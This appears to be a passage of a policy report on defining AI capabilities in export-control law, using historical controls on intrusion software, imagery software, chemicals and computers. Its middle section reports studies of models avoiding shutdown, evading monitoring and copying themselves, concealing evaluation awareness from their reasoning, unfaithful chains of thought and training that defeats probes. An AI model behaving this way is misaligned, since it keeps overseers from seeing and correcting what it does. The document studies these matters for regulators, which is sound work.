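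Companies had a commercial interest in avoiding licences, so the volume of complaints alone is weak evidence. The government's response is better evidence. It negotiated changes to the text with the other Wassenaar states in 2016 and 2017 instead of amending its own proposal, and the states published the changes in December 2017. The new wording covers products for the "command and control" of intrusion software, whereas the old wording covered any product that operated or communicated with it. Two notes exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and products limited to basic software updates.

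The United States adopted the revised controls in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. It added a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations but restricts many government buyers. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product against an information system without its owner's authorisation.

The definition of intrusion software, including its reference to the standard execution path, did not change. The negotiators and the bureau made the control workable by adding conditions about function, activity, buyer and use. Authorisation distinguishes a penetration tester from a criminal hacker, and no description of the technique could have captured it because both may run identical software.

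In 2014, Bratus and colleagues had proposed defining "exfiltration software" instead of intrusion software. Their definition would have covered software designed to transmit data it did not create, unless the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator had given informed permission. Spyware has to send data to whoever is spying, so the definition closely matches the harm. It is mainly behavioural, and a tester could check much of it by watching network traffic and the permission screens. It would not have covered software that wipes a disk without sending anything, but the 2013 controls were not meant for that. Ruohonen and Kimppa reviewed the debate in 2019 and found that rigorous definitions of cyber weapons remain hard to write.

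### Geospatial imagery software

The United States named a particular kind of neural network in a control that took effect on 6 January 2020. A deep convolutional neural network passes small filters across an image to detect local patterns, then combines them over many layers into larger ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) imposed a licence requirement, again for every destination except Canada, on software specially designed to train such a network to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of points that describe a surface). The software had to do all of the following:

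1. provide a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples;
2. reduce the variation between pixels by normalising the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples;
3. train a deep convolutional neural network on the examples;
4. use the trained network to identify objects by matching the "rotational pattern" from the positive examples.

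The bureau made this definition very narrow, avoiding the breadth of the intrusion software definition. According to the law firm WSGR, software that lacked any one of the four features was probably not controlled, but separate programs that had all four when combined probably were. Anyone could check the first feature by opening the program, and an engineer with the source code could check the second and third. The fourth, matching rotational patterns, is harder to check because it depends on what the network's filters learned to do during training, which can't be read from the source code.

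Developers could easily build software with the same military value that fell outside the definition. A command-line program fell outside it because it has no graphical interface. So did a program that teaches a network to recognise a tank from any angle by training it on many rotated copies of each image, because this adds variation instead of removing it. A finished model that only identifies objects does not fit a control on training software, even if the model is convolutional, because it does not train anything.

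The control's most important omission appeared within the year. In October 2020, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention instead of convolution to relate them to each other. Attention is also the mechanism behind language models. Training software for a pure vision transformer would fail the third criterion, however well the model detected missile launchers. Google's researchers were trying to build better image models and had no need to avoid an export control. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) points out that the control also excludes general-purpose models. A user could ask Kimi K3, which accepts images as well as text, to count the aircraft on a runway, but it was not specially designed for training a convolutional network on satellite pictures.

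The control seems to have lapsed. The Bureau of Industry and Security had placed the software in a temporary category that lasts one year, and it used both of the one-year extensions available while the government seeks agreement abroad. The bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the Wassenaar states did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not discuss the US proposal enough in 2021. The second extension ran until 6 January 2023. After that, the software would lose its specific listing unless the bureau moved it to another entry or published a further extension, which required a decision by a senior official.

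The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which lists the items in this category, still gave the January 2023 expiry date two years after it had passed. A June 2026 copy from CustomsMobile shows the same date and no amendment since January 2022. The table also retains an epoxy whose date passed in 2016, so the software's presence there does not show that the control is still in force. The pandemic took up most of the time available for negotiation, so the lapse does not prove that the definition was bad. But by January 2023 the United States would have been asking its partners to control one of several methods for the same task.

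### Neural and systolic array computers

For decades the Wassenaar list has included an entry (4A004 in most national versions) that covers "systolic array computers", "neural computers" and "optical computers" and sets no performance limit. An early version of the list used these words, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's current list still does. Over the same period, the limit in a neighbouring entry, on equipment for linking computers, rose from 80 megabytes per second to 2 gigabytes per second per link.

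Entry 4A004 has remained stable but no longer describes the machines that matter, so its stability does not count in favour of mechanistic definitions. The definition of a neural computer refers to a device that mimics the behaviour of neurons, with hardware that can adjust the weights and connections between its components on the basis of earlier data. The graphics processors that train most of today's neural networks do not obviously fit, because they are fast general-purpose arithmetic machines and the weights are numbers in memory that software adjusts. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in their circuits and are mostly research devices, fit much better. An official who read only the heading could easily assume that graphics processors were the better fit.

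The systolic array entry is more awkward because its definition differs from ordinary engineering usage. Engineers use the term for a grid of small arithmetic units through which data moves in step, with each unit doing part of the calculation and passing the result to its neighbour. Google's tensor processing units, a leading family of AI chips, multiply matrices this way. The US regulations, as The IT Law Wiki quotes them, define a systolic array computer as one in which the flow and modification of data is "dynamically controllable at the logic gate level by the user". A customer who programs a tensor processing unit chooses the calculations but cannot rearrange the logic gates, so the chip seems to be outside the entry although it contains a systolic array. A field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, comes closer to the legal definition even when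 it isn't configured as a systolic array.

Guidance from JMCTI, a Japanese association of machinery exporters, complicates this reading. It repeats the logic-gate definition, but its examples include an image-processing board and a systolic neural-network chip. An exporter who relied on the examples might apply for a licence that the definition does not require. Since 2022, the United States has controlled AI chips mainly through measures of processing performance instead of relying on this entry. The computer measure it adopted in 2006 weights processors by type, but it uses architecture only to adjust a performance figure.

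### Chemicals and named models

Control lists define many chemicals by structure, which works well. A list can give a substance's name and its CAS number, a unique identifier from the Chemical Abstracts Service. A laboratory can then establish whether a sample is that substance, usually by mass spectrometry, without knowing its intended use, and two competent laboratories should reach the same result.

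A control list can identify substances precisely and still include the wrong ones. In a rule implementing the 2015 Wassenaar changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) removed polymers that the list had identified by name and CAS number, because tests showed that they lacked the property that had caused concern. The list had used chemical identity as a proxy for that property, though the mistake was easy to discover and correct.

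The other weakness is that a chemist can make a close relative of a listed substance. Drafters can respond by listing a whole family of substances. For the family that includes the nerve agent sarin, the Chemical Weapons Convention fixes the core of the molecule but allows any of four small carbon groups at one position and a chain or ring of up to ten carbon atoms at another. A molecule with eleven carbon atoms at the second position is not covered. None of the listed families covered the Novichok nerve agents, and the convention's members added them to the list only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. The attack was still illegal, because the convention also bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The list determines what companies must declare and what inspectors may check.

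A model's name is the nearest AI parallel to a chemical's name. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including those in the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

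Nobody needed a benchmark to know which models the directive covered, which is an advantage in an emergency. But a developer can rename a model, or change it without renaming it. A regulator could identify the weights exactly with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight would change the hash, so the slightest further training would take the model outside the definition. The altered model would almost certainly work as before, whereas a chemist who alters a nerve agent has to find out whether the result is still poisonous.

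### When a mechanism can define a capability

A mechanism makes a good definition if the harm depends on it and an inspector can check for it. Sarin poisons people because of its structure, and a laboratory can identify that structure. An inspector could also check for most of the features in the geospatial control, but the military advantage came from finding objects in images, which other methods could do as well. The definition of intrusion software had problems with both conditions. A spy who logs in with a stolen password doesn't change any execution path, and an inspector cannot find the "standard" path in the code.

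How much a harm depends on a particular mechanism is a matter of degree, because there is nearly always another way to cause it. The important factors are how difficult and expensive the alternative is to develop, and whether people will develop it for other reasons. Developing a new nerve agent is dangerous, specialised work with almost no civilian market, whereas new neural network architectures have an enormous one. A definition that names today's architecture is therefore likely to become outdated even if nobody tries to evade it.

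A definition must also exclude harmless products, and this may be the greater obstacle for AI. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that AI systems have no distinctive hardware or software components that a government could restrict without impeding ordinary computing, and that what they learn from data sets them apart. A translation model and a model that helps with cyberattacks can share the same architecture. Proposals to define AI agents by architecture, for instance by a loop with access to tools, have the same problem, because a harmless coding assistant also runs in such a loop.

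## Whether internal reasoning can be measured well enough for law

An inspector can check most architectural claims, but these claims tend to cover the wrong systems. Cognitive claims are difficult mainly because evidence for them is hard to get. How a model reasons may be a good guide to what it will do next, but an examiner can study that reasoning only through the reasoning text the model writes before its answer and the numbers inside the network while it runs.

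### Why the process might matter

The best-known argument for looking inside a system is in Block's 1981 philosophy of mind paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagines a machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so in principle a team of programmers could write out every one in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that no amount of behaviour, actual or potential, can settle whether a system is intelligent.

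By the paper's rough count, the machine would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block was attacking a definition, so one conceivable counterexample was enough. Legislators have less reason to worry about a machine that nobody can build. They also don't need to decide what counts as intelligent, since the harm is the same whether or not the machine is intelligent.

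Block's argument assumes two systems that behave alike in every possible situation. It becomes more useful to a regulator if we extend it, as Block did not, to systems that behave alike in a sample of situations. A regulator sees only a sample, and very different processes can look the same within it. Block's machine, for example, works only up to the length of conversation that its programmers planned for. If they planned for an hour, a judge who continued into a second would get no reply. Anyone who knew how the machine worked could have predicted this, but a transcript of the first hour would not have shown it.

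Block's other example is closer to real cases. Jones, who is not a chess player, plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other. He appears brilliant, but his results don't show how he would do against a single opponent. Similarly, when a model recites memorised solutions to hacking exercises, its results don't show how it would do on unfamiliar ones. An examiner who could find out how the results were produced would see the problem in both cases.

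*Mind the Gap*, a March 2026 paper by Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego (not the 2024 work mentioned earlier, which has the same main title), makes a more practical case for mechanistic definitions. It compares eleven descriptions of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision), mostly from public bodies, with six developers' technical documentation. Many of the descriptions attribute human thought to the software. Guidance from New South Wales, for instance, refers to agents that learn and remember. In a standard deployment, the model's weights are fixed and its "memory" is stored text that another program puts back into the prompt. A rule requiring a new assessment whenever an agent "learned" would therefore depend on an event that does not occur in such a deployment.

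Osmond and Jego want the law to target the execution loop, the tools an agent may use and the controls on its access to data. If an agent reads medical records that it did not need, they would ask why the developer gave it access, not what the agent decided. An inspector can answer that from the permission settings. Their claims are all about architecture, and they reject cognitive wording, so their paper does not support a legal test of reasoning. But such wording is hard to avoid, and their own proposed definition describes a system as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

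Permissions are sensible to regulate when a company deploys an agent, but they do not show how capable the model is. If an engineer put Kimi K3 and a much weaker model in the same loop with the same tools, K3 might be the only one to get through a corporate network. Osmond and Jego also go too far in treating the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, as a strict limit on what an agent does. Telling a model not to take an action only makes that action less likely, whereas a permission setting can block it.

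### The case for describing only behaviour

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much a short instruction at the end of a prompt changes a model's answers. He tested several versions of the Qwen3 model on 76 scenarios designed to draw out conduct such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring or copying itself, and another model judged the answers. One 30-billion-parameter version gave answers showing such conduct 81.69 per cent of the time when the instruction encouraged it to preserve its ability to finish the task, and 2.82 per cent of the time when the instruction demanded openness and compliance.

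The model may have a lasting goal of self-preservation, which the second instruction suppresses, or it may have no such goal and go along with whatever the prompt suggests. Hoscilowicz points out that incompatible accounts of a model's internal workings can fit the same observations, so he limits his claims to what the model produced under a stated protocol. A law has good reason to do the same, because a court can check what happened under a protocol without choosing between the accounts. However, a gap of 79 percentage points means that a result under one instruction is a poor guide to the result under another, so a drafter who does not rely on internal explanations has to be more careful about which prompts the test includes.

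People can also easily read too much into failures, as a dispute in 2025 showed. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions but failed almost completely beyond a certain size, and near that point they wrote less reasoning despite having room for more. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that the models had a basic limitation in reasoning.

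Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days that the marking was at fault. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out within their output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models lost marks for not solving them. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would generate the moves for 15 discs, models wrote one that worked. Including the impossible puzzles was plainly an error, but output limits do not explain failures on puzzles whose solutions would have fitted within them. The two sides could agree on what the models had produced and still disagree about whether the models were reasoning. Courts would face the same dispute if a statute used the word "reasons".

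The broadest version of the dispute concerns general intelligence. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already have it. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they said that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way. Johnson's summary for the University of California lists their three levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific discovery. The four judged that the leading models had met the first two.

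In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) object that these levels are only as reliable as the tests they are based on. A score reflects both a system's ability to solve problems and its exposure to similar material in training, and outsiders cannot separate the two because developers keep the training data secret. They would instead look for five architectural features, including a layer that coordinates specialised parts and the integration of several senses through a body. They later revised the paper to answer Chen and colleagues.

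The point about exposure weakens a law about harm less than it weakens a theory of intelligence, because a model that learned to break into networks through extensive exposure can still break into them. The five features would not help a legislature much, because a system with no body can carry out a cyberattack, and Subasioglu and Subasioglu chose them to guide research, which a statute does not have to do.

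In a comment on the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin repeated the look-up table objection and added that when we judge a person by conversation, we already know that a human brain produced the words. That knowledge is part of our evidence, and so is whatever we know about how a machine produces its answers. On this view, an examiner should consider internal evidence if it is any good, even under a definition that refers only to behaviour.

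### Written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reports what led to the answer. To test for faithfulness, they usually add something to the prompt that could change the answer, then check whether the text mentions it. For example, an examiner asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch.

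A 2025 experiment found that when a hint influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the method to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Written reasoning therefore often contains information about what influenced an answer, but how often depends heavily on the model.

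The measured rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint also depends on the classifier. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of cases, and the same list followed by a panel of three language models found one in 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7 per cent.

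The disagreement was much larger for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to defer to others. The panel method counted 97.3 per cent of these cases as faithful, and Sonnet counted 53.9 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. If a model writes "the professor suggested B" and then gives a chemical argument for B, the pattern list would count this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter reader might say that the model presented the chemistry as its reason. Such differences can change which model ranks highest, as with Qwen3.5-27B, which came first of the 12 under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet.

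A statute could improve consistency by naming one classifier, much as a behavioural definition names one test, but the choice would be hard to justify. These classifiers rest on different ideas of what an honest explanation is, whereas a test of network intrusion can at least resemble a real intrusion. The method also works only because the examiner planted the cause of the answer. Outside the experiment nobody knows the cause, and people would read the reasoning to find it.

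### Measurements of internal activity

An investigator with access to a model's weights can examine its activations instead of relying on its text. Activations are long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers train it on labelled examples to give high scores to one category and low scores to another.

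They usually report the result as an AUC (or AUROC). This is the probability that a random example from the first category scores higher than a random example from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores in both categories follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies a fraction

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

of each category, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.95 then means an error rate of about 12 per cent, and an AUC of 0.7 means about 36 per cent.

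Probes can work well when the labels are reliable. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probes that detected hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, in three models. The probes were at least 80 per cent accurate on every natural-language benchmark, while methods that compared repeated answers stayed near chance. Researchers can tell when such a probe is right by checking the statement against the facts.

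It is hard to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested, which matters because it may then behave differently. Researchers usually have no independent record of this, so they have used benchmark questions as examples of testing and real users' messages as examples of ordinary use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe this way on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had ordinary messages rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten messages as tests, so it was mostly detecting the format.

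After Devbunova retrained the probe on examples in which layout and purpose varied separately, its error fell to 7.2 per cent. This is encouraging, but the new test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise the collections. AdvBench and HarmBench are well-known sets of safety tests, but neither version of the probe classified any of their prompts as a test.

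Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models. At the best layer of each, a probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. The researchers then compared the probe's score for each prompt with how far the model's answer showed awareness of a test. The correlation never reached 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction in the activations. The correlation was weak partly because the models rarely mentioned testing. A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, the models referred to testing more. The direction therefore has some influence on what models write, but the probe's score for a given prompt hardly predicts how far the answer will show awareness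 of a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct experiment so far, which dealt with the missing labels by training a model to supply them. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they recognise an evaluation. They then trained it to leave both the symbol and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. A system prompt stating that the conversation was not an evaluation cut the symbol's frequency to below 1 per cent, while one stating that it was an evaluation raised the frequency on HarmBench from 5.0 to 94.3 per cent.

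Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used three methods:

- linear probes, the best of which had a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts;
- the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words that the model is disposed to produce, with a best median of 0.717;
- activation oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations, with a best median of 0.632.

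By the formula above, even the best of these methods would be wrong about a third of the time. Its AUC was 0.821 on real users' messages but 0.516, close to guessing, on another set. These figures slightly overstate the methods' performance, because the researchers picked the best of many variants after seeing the results. However, some apparent errors may be faults in the label, because on tasks that involved tools the symbol rarely appeared even when the prompt said that the model was under evaluation.

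All of these methods look for a state that arises while a model processes a prompt, but a dangerous capability is a lasting property of the model, and one such as network intrusion appears only over dozens of steps. To train a probe for such a capability, researchers would need many models already sorted by behavioural tests of that capability, so the probe would reproduce the tests' errors and add some of its own.

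### What a legal trigger requires

A second examiner should be able to reproduce the result. Probes meet this requirement better than judgements about written reasoning, because two examiners who use the same weights, prompts, layer and probe should get almost the same number. Both examiners need the weights, though. Anyone can download K3's, but for a closed model they would depend on the developer or on a legal power to demand access.

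The result should also mean the same thing for different models, and probes do badly on this test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best layer for a probe was layer 4 of 41 in Google's Gemma 2 9B, layer 46 of 47 in the base version of Gemma 3 12B, and layer 16 in the version of Gemma 3 12B trained to follow instructions. An examiner would have to use labelled examples to find the right layer in every new model. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) covers 11 models, and the highest probe score, an AUC of 0.873, came from one with only a billion parameters. Yet in its answers, that model told tests from ordinary use with 50.8 per cent accuracy, which is close to chance. A limit such as "a probe score above 0.8" would therefore not mean the same thing across models.

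Further training can also change a probe's reading. Heidari and colleagues compared versions of the Olmo models before and after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the two versions' probe directions, which is 1 when the directions are identical, was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. This was ordinary fine-tuning, not intended to mislead anyone, but a developer who wanted to defeat a fixed probe could start with the same method.

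Developers can shape written reasoning even more easily. Before Donnelly and colleagues trained their model, 44.5 per cent of its responses to BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, included a remark that it was answering a test question. After they trained it with standard fine-tuning methods, 11.0 per cent included such a remark, although the symbol appeared in 63.2 per cent.

The same thing may happen without anyone intending it. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AISI results on two of Anthropic's models. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of evaluations, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent, so a regulator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling.

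Questioning a model directly does not solve the problem, because a developer can train its answers as well. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a model that was trained to report whether experimenters had interfered with its activations and answered correctly in all 200 trials. A developer could presumably train a model to give the wrong answer just as reliably.

The permissions and loops that Osmond and Jego favour are the mechanistic evidence that comes closest to meeting these requirements. Two engineers should read the same settings in the same way, whichever model is involved. A developer could misreport the settings, but an inspector can compare them with the log of what the agent did. However, permissions and loops describe a particular deployment rather than the model.

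### Internal evidence as a definition and as a check

A legislature could make internal evidence part of the definition itself, for example by regulating any model that "plans to evade monitoring". This would repeat a problem with the "standard execution path" in the intrusion software controls, where an inspector had to infer something the code did not record. A developer could train the planning out of a model's written reasoning without changing its conduct. The rule might also cover a harmless model that discussed monitoring because a user asked about it. A court could not rely on activations to correct either mistake, because the best current detector was wrong about a third of the time in a fairly easy experiment.

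The other use of internal measurements is to support or cast doubt on a behavioural finding. A weaker method can suffice here, because a mistake leads to another test rather than a change in the model's legal status. Suppose an examiner runs a model 100 times on a simulated network, and the model represents the situation as a test in 10 of those runs. A detector that is wrong a third of the time would flag about 7 of those 10 runs and 30 of the other 90. Only about 7 of the 37 flagged runs would be affected, so a flag would be poor evidence about any particular run. But the examiner could recheck most of the affected runs by repeating just those 37 in a more realistic setting.

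Written reasoning is more informative when it contains a warning sign than when it does not. If a model stops at step 8 of an attack and its reasoning contains a remark that a high score might lead to restrictions, the examiner has good grounds to distrust the low score. The absence of such a remark is only weak reassurance, because training may have removed such remarks. Internal evidence can also cast doubt on a high score, for example if a model recites a published solution before it has inspected the target machine. The model's legal status would still depend on how it performed when the examiner retested it.

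A drafter could base the legal trigger on a model's behaviour, require developers to preserve the reasoning text and give examiners access to activations, and make signs of concealment or memorisation a ground for further testing. This would not be enough for a model that recognised every test and always held back. Only internal evidence would directly show what such a model could do, and present methods cannot supply that evidence reliably. A regulator worried about this case would need a second trigger that does not depend on the model's behaviour, such as training compute.

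## Choosing a performance measure: the computer controls of the 1990s and 2000s

A legislature that decides to regulate by performance still has to choose what to measure and where to set the limit. US officials made both choices for computers between 1991 and 2006. They had to keep raising the limit, and eventually had to replace the measure too.

### What CTP counted

At first, under a 1984 accord, the United States and Japan jointly controlled the ten or so fastest computers by name rather than by a performance measure. The terms were unpublished, and manufacturers came to think the decisions were arbitrary. In 1990 CoCom, the Western export control group that preceded the Wassenaar Arrangement, adopted a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

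According to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned, CTP depended on how fast each processor worked, on its word length (the number of bits in the numbers it handled) and, to a lesser extent, on how quickly data moved inside the machine. The formula multiplied a processor's rate by

1/3 + L/96,

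where L is the word length in bits. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half.

Manufacturers calculated a computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP) from its design and did not have to run the machine. Although officials called CTP a measure of performance, it was therefore a proxy, and in this respect it was closer to a training-compute figure than to the result of a simulated network attack.

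Regulators had good reasons for this choice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says a rating for export control must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and able to produce one number for each computer. A test on real programs would not be independent of software, because tuning the software can sometimes double a machine's speed on a given task.

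### The limits by destination and buyer

The best-known limits from this period belong to more than one series. In 1991 the United States and Japan set 195 MTOPS as the level at which a computer counted as a "supercomputer". In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) raised this to 1,500 MTOPS in *Computers* (1994). Above that level, exporters faced special security conditions that varied with the destination, such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine. Slower machines could still need a licence, so controls began below both figures.

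In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and could sell almost nothing to Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel, and at first had separate limits for civilian and military buyers. The table gives the levels, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a licence. The figures come from *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress.

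| Date | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Merged into Tier 1 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | Merged into Tier 1 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The general control list had its own limit, below which a computer could go almost anywhere without a licence. If a computer was above the list limit but below the Tier 3 limit, an exporter could ship it to China under a licence exception, after certifying that the sale met certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced that the list limit had risen from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS that December. Both numbers had also been used as Tier 3 limits, with a different meaning. A sale to China needed a licence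 above 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, whereas in 2003, before the December change, the same number was the point at which a computer came onto the list.

The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold between January 1996 and March 2002, doubling about every 16 months. This is a fairer measure of the increase than the almost thousandfold rise from 195 to 190,000 over twelve years, because those two limits served different purposes.

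### How the number went stale

The limits rose because ordinary products kept reaching them. By 1993, makers of workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) had begun to find that they were making supercomputers under the 195 MTOPS definition. In *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, Johnston (1998) recounts the American Electronics Association's complaint that buyers could turn a mid-range workstation into a supercomputer, like "a Lego set", by swapping in a board with faster processors.

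In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A single chip exceeded both the 1994 definition of a supercomputer and the limit that had applied to military buyers in Tier 3 from 1996. By 2004, McLoughlin and Fergusson report, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so exporting many of them to a civilian buyer in China would have required a licence under the 1996 rules.

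Officials responded by basing the limits on computers the industry was about to sell. They expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so they set the August 2000 limit slightly higher, at 28,000. That limit lasted less than five months. The second limit after it, 190,000 MTOPS, which the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) put into force in March 2002, matched the rating of a popular server design with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips.

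Officials repeatedly overlooked one limit when they raised the others. A provision on sales to countries that supported terrorism exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress. By the time the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) deleted the exemption, the relevant controls no longer covered any computer that slow.

An agency can fix an outdated limit by raising it, provided that faster machines differ from slower ones only in speed. CTP had a second problem that a higher limit did not solve.

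### How the measure stopped tracking performance

In December 1997 officials, industry representatives and academics met to decide whether MTOPS was still adequate. They found that designs had become so diverse that the performance of delivered machines varied from the calculated rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen. GAO attributed the problem to the formula's heavy reliance on a processor's clock rate. The formula did not account for how long a processor waited for data from memory, or how quickly data moved between parts of the machine.

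An error of that size matters near a limit. Suppose two computers complete the same simulation in the same time, but one is rated at 20,000 MTOPS and the other at 40,000. Under the August 2000 rule, a Chinese university could buy the first without a licence but not the second.

Clusters were a more serious problem. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked so that each works on part of a problem. Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters from readily available parts with a performance of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed this in February 2000. That was two and a half times the limit the government adopted in August 2000. Adding up the ratings of individual chips, about 20 of the fastest mass-market chips available that August would have been enough to reach 70,000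 MTOPS. An exporter could sell each of the component machines freely, and officials applying a rule about single machines could not know what a buyer would do with many of them.

The 70,000 figure does overstate what a buyer gained. Adding up ratings assumes that the processors never wait for one another, but in many simulations each processor needs constant updates from its neighbours. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. A user has to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between machines, disks and archives, and without a vendor's software the staff must do all this by hand. But the officials also said that the expertise to build clusters existed worldwide, including in China and India. One Indian facility that advertised its clusters was on a US government list of buyers suspected of links to weapons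 programmes.

Raising the limit to 70,000 MTOPS would have removed the inconsistency, but it would also have let buyers get a single machine with that rating, along with the vendor's software and support. Such a machine was worth more to them than a cluster with the same nominal rating.

Commerce's advisers considered three replacements for MTOPS:

- Counting processors would have been simpler, and officials would not have had to change the limit each time chips improved. But the industry had no agreed definition of a processor, and very powerful single processors would have needed exceptions.
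- Measuring power consumption relative to a computer's size failed because two equally fast machines could score differently if one had a larger case.
- Linpack, a standard set of equations that a computer solves against the clock, was the only one of the three that tested a machine by running it. The result changed with the operating system, which the exporter might not know, and some industry representatives warned that designers could find ways round any fixed benchmark.

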